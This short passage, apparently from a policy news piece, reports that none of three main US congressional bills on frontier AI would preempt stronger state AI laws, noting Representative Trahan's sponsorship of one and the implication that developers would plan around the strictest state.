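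Opinion in Congress has moved toward letting states keep stronger AI laws. Hashim and colleagues note that none of the three main bills on frontier AI would override such laws, which they call a remarkable shift. Trahan, who co-wrote the June draft, is behind one of the three. If a federal minimum passed, developers would still have to plan for the strictest state in which their models could do harm.
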